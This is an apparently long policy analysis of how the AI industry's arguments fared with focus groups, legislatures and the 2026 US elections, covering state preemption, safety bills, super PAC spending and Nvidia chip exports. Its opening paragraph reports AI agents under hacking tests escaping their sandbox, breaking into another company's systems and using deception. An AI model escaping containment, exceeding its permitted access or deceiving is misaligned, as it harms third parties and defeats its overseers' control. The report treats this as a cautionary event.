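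For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real event. That July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, some of them escaped the "sandbox" meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also used deception. No user had asked for the attack, so nobody could blame a customer.

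Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Engagious did not assign people at random to hear the story, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it replaced the complaint that AI makes people stupid with the complaint that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The August groups may also have been more worried from the start. Engagious did not report how many people took part or who paid for the research, and focus groups are usually small.

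But the explanation is plausible. People have to decide whether to trust someone who predicts a disaster, but they don't need to trust anyone's foresight to believe in a break-in that has already happened. Internal documents helped smokers who sued cigarette makers in a similar way, because the smokers could point to a written record instead of only making an accusation.

Even in the July groups, participants who were not worried about a catastrophe favoured the six safety policies that Engagious tested, which included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucrats. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. The industry may do better by appealing to these doubts about government than by promising abundance.

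The race argument did best with conservative men. Some worried that the United States would restrain itself while China remained unrestrained. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they seem to have taken the danger from China as a reason to restrain both countries rather than let American companies go faster.

### Whose minds change?

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. People moved towards the middle after hearing the opposing view, so an industry message can influence people who disagree with it. McCright and colleagues found a different pattern on climate change, where denial worked best on conservatives, who were already the most sceptical.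 Americans have had decades to take sides on climate change, but few had taken sides on AI by 2024.

The AI industry may find younger voters easier to persuade. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory government review of powerful models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation by a smaller margin than others did. Legislators and their staff resemble this group more than the average voter, so the industry's arguments may persuade them more than polls of the public suggest.

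None of the experiments on AI described here tested the race argument as companies now use it, against a particular safety law. A proper test would randomly divide people into four groups and give them all a neutral description of the law. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read that the law would help China win, a third would also read that the companies knew they were endangering the public, and a fourth would read both. Researchers would then ask everyone what they thought of the law, and ask again a month later.

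Such a test would need around 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in support from 64 to 61 percent, which is about what the optimistic statement caused. Four groups would take 16,000 people, more than any of the studies above. Smaller experiments could easily miss a three-point drop, which would be enough to decide a close vote.

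## Did the AI industry's arguments hold in legislatures and the 2026 elections?

The AI industry's biggest request to American legislators has been for federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. Congress has passed no broad AI law, so preemption would leave developers with few binding rules. The industry and its allies have asked for it repeatedly since 2025, and the responses show how well their arguments persuade legislators.

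### A veto in California

The industry won its first big fight over a state law. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that AI's national security risks should be left to the federal government. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

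Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. That objection to the bill's design left room for another bill. The industry's victory lasted a year, until Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's milder law on safety policies and incident reports.

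### Ninety-nine votes to one

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a CCIA count cited by Broadband Breakfast. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of that summer's budget bill. His proposal would have taken funding from states that enforced AI rules, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

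The amendment that removed it came from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared losing state laws that protected children and musicians. Public Citizen, a consumer group, credited the defeat to an alliance that included social conservatives, parents' groups and doctors, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). These opponents objected to losing protections against harms they could already see, and few were mainly worried about AI escaping human control. The argument about the race with China did little to address concerns such as a parent's worry about a chatbot.

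But the opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and the House had passed a version of it in May.

President Trump tried again in November, asking Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill. He argued that state overregulation threatened a major source of economic growth, and that a single federal standard would keep America ahead of China. Several House Republicans objected that preemption would violate states' rights, as Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reports, and the attempt failed.

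Reason's case for preemption does not depend on China. It argues that a big company can afford lawyers to track dozens of state laws and a start-up cannot, so the differences between states protect the large companies that the laws were supposed to restrain. This is a fair objection to broad laws on how businesses use AI, but it applies less to laws like SB 53, whose main duties fall on the largest developers.

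The argument against a patchwork of state laws also supports a single national rule, whether strict or lenient, but in 2025 its supporters proposed almost nothing to replace the state laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call (*What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026) that the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing."

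### An order, a letter and a framework

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot override state law by executive order, and the administration was slow to carry this one out. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the onerous laws and still had not finished by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

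The administration had more success when it pressured a legislature directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House and a former Google sales manager, had proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", and the legislature did not pass it. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Local issues may have decided that primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop Republican voters from nominating him.

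On March 20, the White House published a four-page framework for a national AI law, which had no legal force. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it responded to "50 different state regulatory regimes" that threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race." The framework also promised to protect children and keep electricity prices down, two concerns that had helped defeat the moratorium. House Republican leaders endorsed it immediately. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that it lacked strong accountability for AI companies, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

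Within two months, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, the administration was considering a much stricter policy. Companies would need government clearance before releasing some of the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Apparently, officials who believed strongly in the race with China were still willing to consider a serious delay once a particular model alarmed them.

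### From a freeze to a floor

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered the states' defenders federal safety requirements in return for preemption. Their 269-page draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

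Two technology trade groups supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to preemption, and that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws.

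In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would also let the Commerce Department suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill still barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. But on November 19, after her party had won control of the next Congress, Trahan released an outline that replaced this ban with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones.

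If Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, the July version would prevent a state from requiring a report within 15 days, the deadline in Fiefia's bill. A federal floor would allow the shorter deadline, and a company operating nationwide would in practice have to meet the strictest state's deadline. That would defeat the purpose of preemption for most of the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1 and that Trahan may proceed without him.

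The industry's public position had softened too. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a conference on December 1 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a consistent national approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that Schruers, Fiefia and a privacy advocate on the same panel agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it.

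### What the industry kept

Despite these defeats for the companies, Congress had still passed no binding safety law for advanced AI by early December 2026. None of the 11 bills that Obernolte and Trahan made from their draft had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The industry also gained ground in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Business groups predicted that the law would lead to tens of thousands of job losses, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on telling people when AI is involved. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped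 "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's legislators may have believed the job forecasts or wanted to avoid the lawsuits. Connecticut's governor heard similar warnings from CCIA that month but signed a broad AI law anyway.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Obernolte and Trahan's draft had also called for outside audits, with large daily fines for companies that failed to comply. The accord may still improve safety if the companies keep their word, but legislators who don't want to pass a law can cite it as a reason not to.

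The leaders who controlled the government still accepted the race argument. On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for pacing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he warned China would overtake the United States if the government stepped in, and that Trump resisted a slowdown for the same reason.

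Johnson then undermined his own argument by saying, according to the Greek news site Insider, that AI companies could regulate themselves and should go ahead and slow down if they wanted to. If a slowdown would hand China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson could answer that companies can speed up again faster than Congress can repeal a law. But that is a reason to write a law that is easy to suspend, and he would be conceding that slowing down need not be a disaster.

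### Companies that want to slow down

In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of pacing. After Amodei's essay in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. The argument that racing China was necessary had depended on the companies making it, but now the heads of three leading companies were saying that the pace was too fast.

They had not given up the race argument altogether, since Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Their remaining claim of necessity is that no company can safely slow down alone, because its competitors would take its customers and set the pace. This is a good excuse for a single company, but also an argument for a law that binds them all. Johnson's invitation to slow down voluntarily does not help with that problem.

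Some opponents of regulation think companies ask for it out of commercial interest. Reason magazine suggested in 2025 that Anthropic wanted rules because large firms could afford to comply and small rivals could not. The suspicion is reasonable, but it would apply more to a costly licensing system than to laws that exempt small developers.

The split also showed in the industry's political spending. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had planned to give the super PAC network Leading the Future a second $25 million. He backed out after many OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, an investor and the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again.

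### Two AI funds in one election

Leading the Future's main opponent in the 2026 elections was Public First, a network that favours stricter regulation and has received money from Anthropic and Amodei. People who had made fortunes from AI were therefore funding both sides. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's account shortly after the vote, when two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

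| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules for AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85 percent) | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |

The win rates are weak evidence of which argument voters preferred. A group that backed only popular incumbents in safe seats could win nearly every race without changing any votes, and Leading the Future supported many such candidates, often with no particular record on AI. Both networks also stayed out of most general election contests, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

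Their biggest direct fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the campaign against him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost. This was the industry's most visible victory of the year, and legislators elsewhere may well have taken it as a warning. But the primary was crowded, and Bores's side outspent Leading the Future almost two to one, so money alone cannot explain the result. The victory also hurt the industry by setting off the protest at OpenAI and mobilising supporters of AI safety.

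Leading the Future's allies did badly when they entered a close race late. They spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who had campaigned on protecting children online. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who helped write the state laws the industry most disliked, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

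### A referendum on what?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Critics of the AI industry claimed much of the credit. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters said AI and data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. In the same poll, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

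But more voters chose every other issue in the list that Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces:

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90 percent |
| Cost of living | 89 percent |
| Iran war | 74 percent |
| Immigration enforcement | 73 percent |
| AI and data centres | 56 percent |

Voters could name as many factors as they liked, so the 56 percent figure does not mean that AI decided anyone's vote. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit poll that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting".

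Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in the midterms. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48 percent of people who opposed data centres in their communities planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 percent for a Republican. The connection remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But opposition to data centres may not have moved those votes, since people who were already turning against Trump could have turned against the data centres he championed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area and still mostly voted Republican.

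Local ballot measures are better evidence than candidate races because no candidate's popularity affected the results. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centres despite the industry's promise of local jobs and tax revenue. However, opposition in these places was presumably already strong enough to force a vote.

But people can vote against a data centre without believing that AI companies are reckless. When asked why they were opposed, 28 percent of opponents in the August survey mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broader distrust of AI or its makers. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, so its results can't distinguish fear of a catastrophe from fear of a higher electricity bill.

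### Advertisements that left out AI

The industry seldom put its arguments to voters. Leading the Future's first advertisement for a candidate, the Texas one about beating China, did not mention AI, although another in the same December 2025 launch opposed Bores. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from one affiliate of Leading the Future praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

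Leaving AI out of the advertisements does not show that the donors had stopped believing their own arguments, because advertisers use whatever is most likely to win, and voters cared more about corruption and the cost of living. But candidates of both parties raised the subject when they were on the popular side of it. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). If Leading the Future had expected the promise of cures or the threat from China to win votes, it could have afforded to advertise those arguments more often.

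Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues after the election that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." She gave no figures for the slogan, but her clients would have preferred to hear that it had worked.

A network that helps a candidate for other reasons cannot count on him to agree with it afterwards. McAdams won and called for federal guardrails, saying that AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids." In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. The money may still have bought access, which can be enough when a lobby mainly wants to weaken or delay a bill.

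### The race argument turns on Nvidia

In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was winning the argument over chip sales to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), he told reporters that American restrictions had not slowed China's progress and warned politicians that the restrictions would only help Chinese firms such as Huawei. Congress dropped new chip limits from that year's defence bill, and the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Some Republicans already distrusted Huang. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Senator John Kennedy said he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on the subject.

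Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of helping to get restricted chips into China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage". He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had never knowingly allowed it (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that profit must never come before national security. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused him of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's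 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Warren's accusation repeats the charge of recklessness almost word for word, except that the danger is China's army instead of AI itself. Companies had spent years telling Congress that the race with China mattered more than almost anything, and senators of both parties now judged one of them by that standard. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race".

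Some of the accusations went beyond what the records show. Warren said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Licensing records released in November show that the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments there. Warren may have been counting less advanced chips that Nvidia sold earlier. The scandal damaged Huang's argument that export limits help Huawei mainly by destroying trust in him, and it doesn't show whether he was right.

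Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting Chinese companies remote access to them. Such limits would reduce Nvidia's sales, but would not slow American AI developers and might protect their lead. Johnson can support the limits and oppose a moratorium for the same reason, to protect that lead.

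### Sixty votes

When Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, they will have several AI bills to consider besides the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, make developers liable for hacking by their agents, and ban superintelligence. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, which would require at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

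After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." The industry can therefore probably block a strict federal law for two more years without persuading the public. But a federal law preempting state AI rules would also need 60 votes, and a stalemate in Washington leaves the states free to act. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, now headed for Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill.
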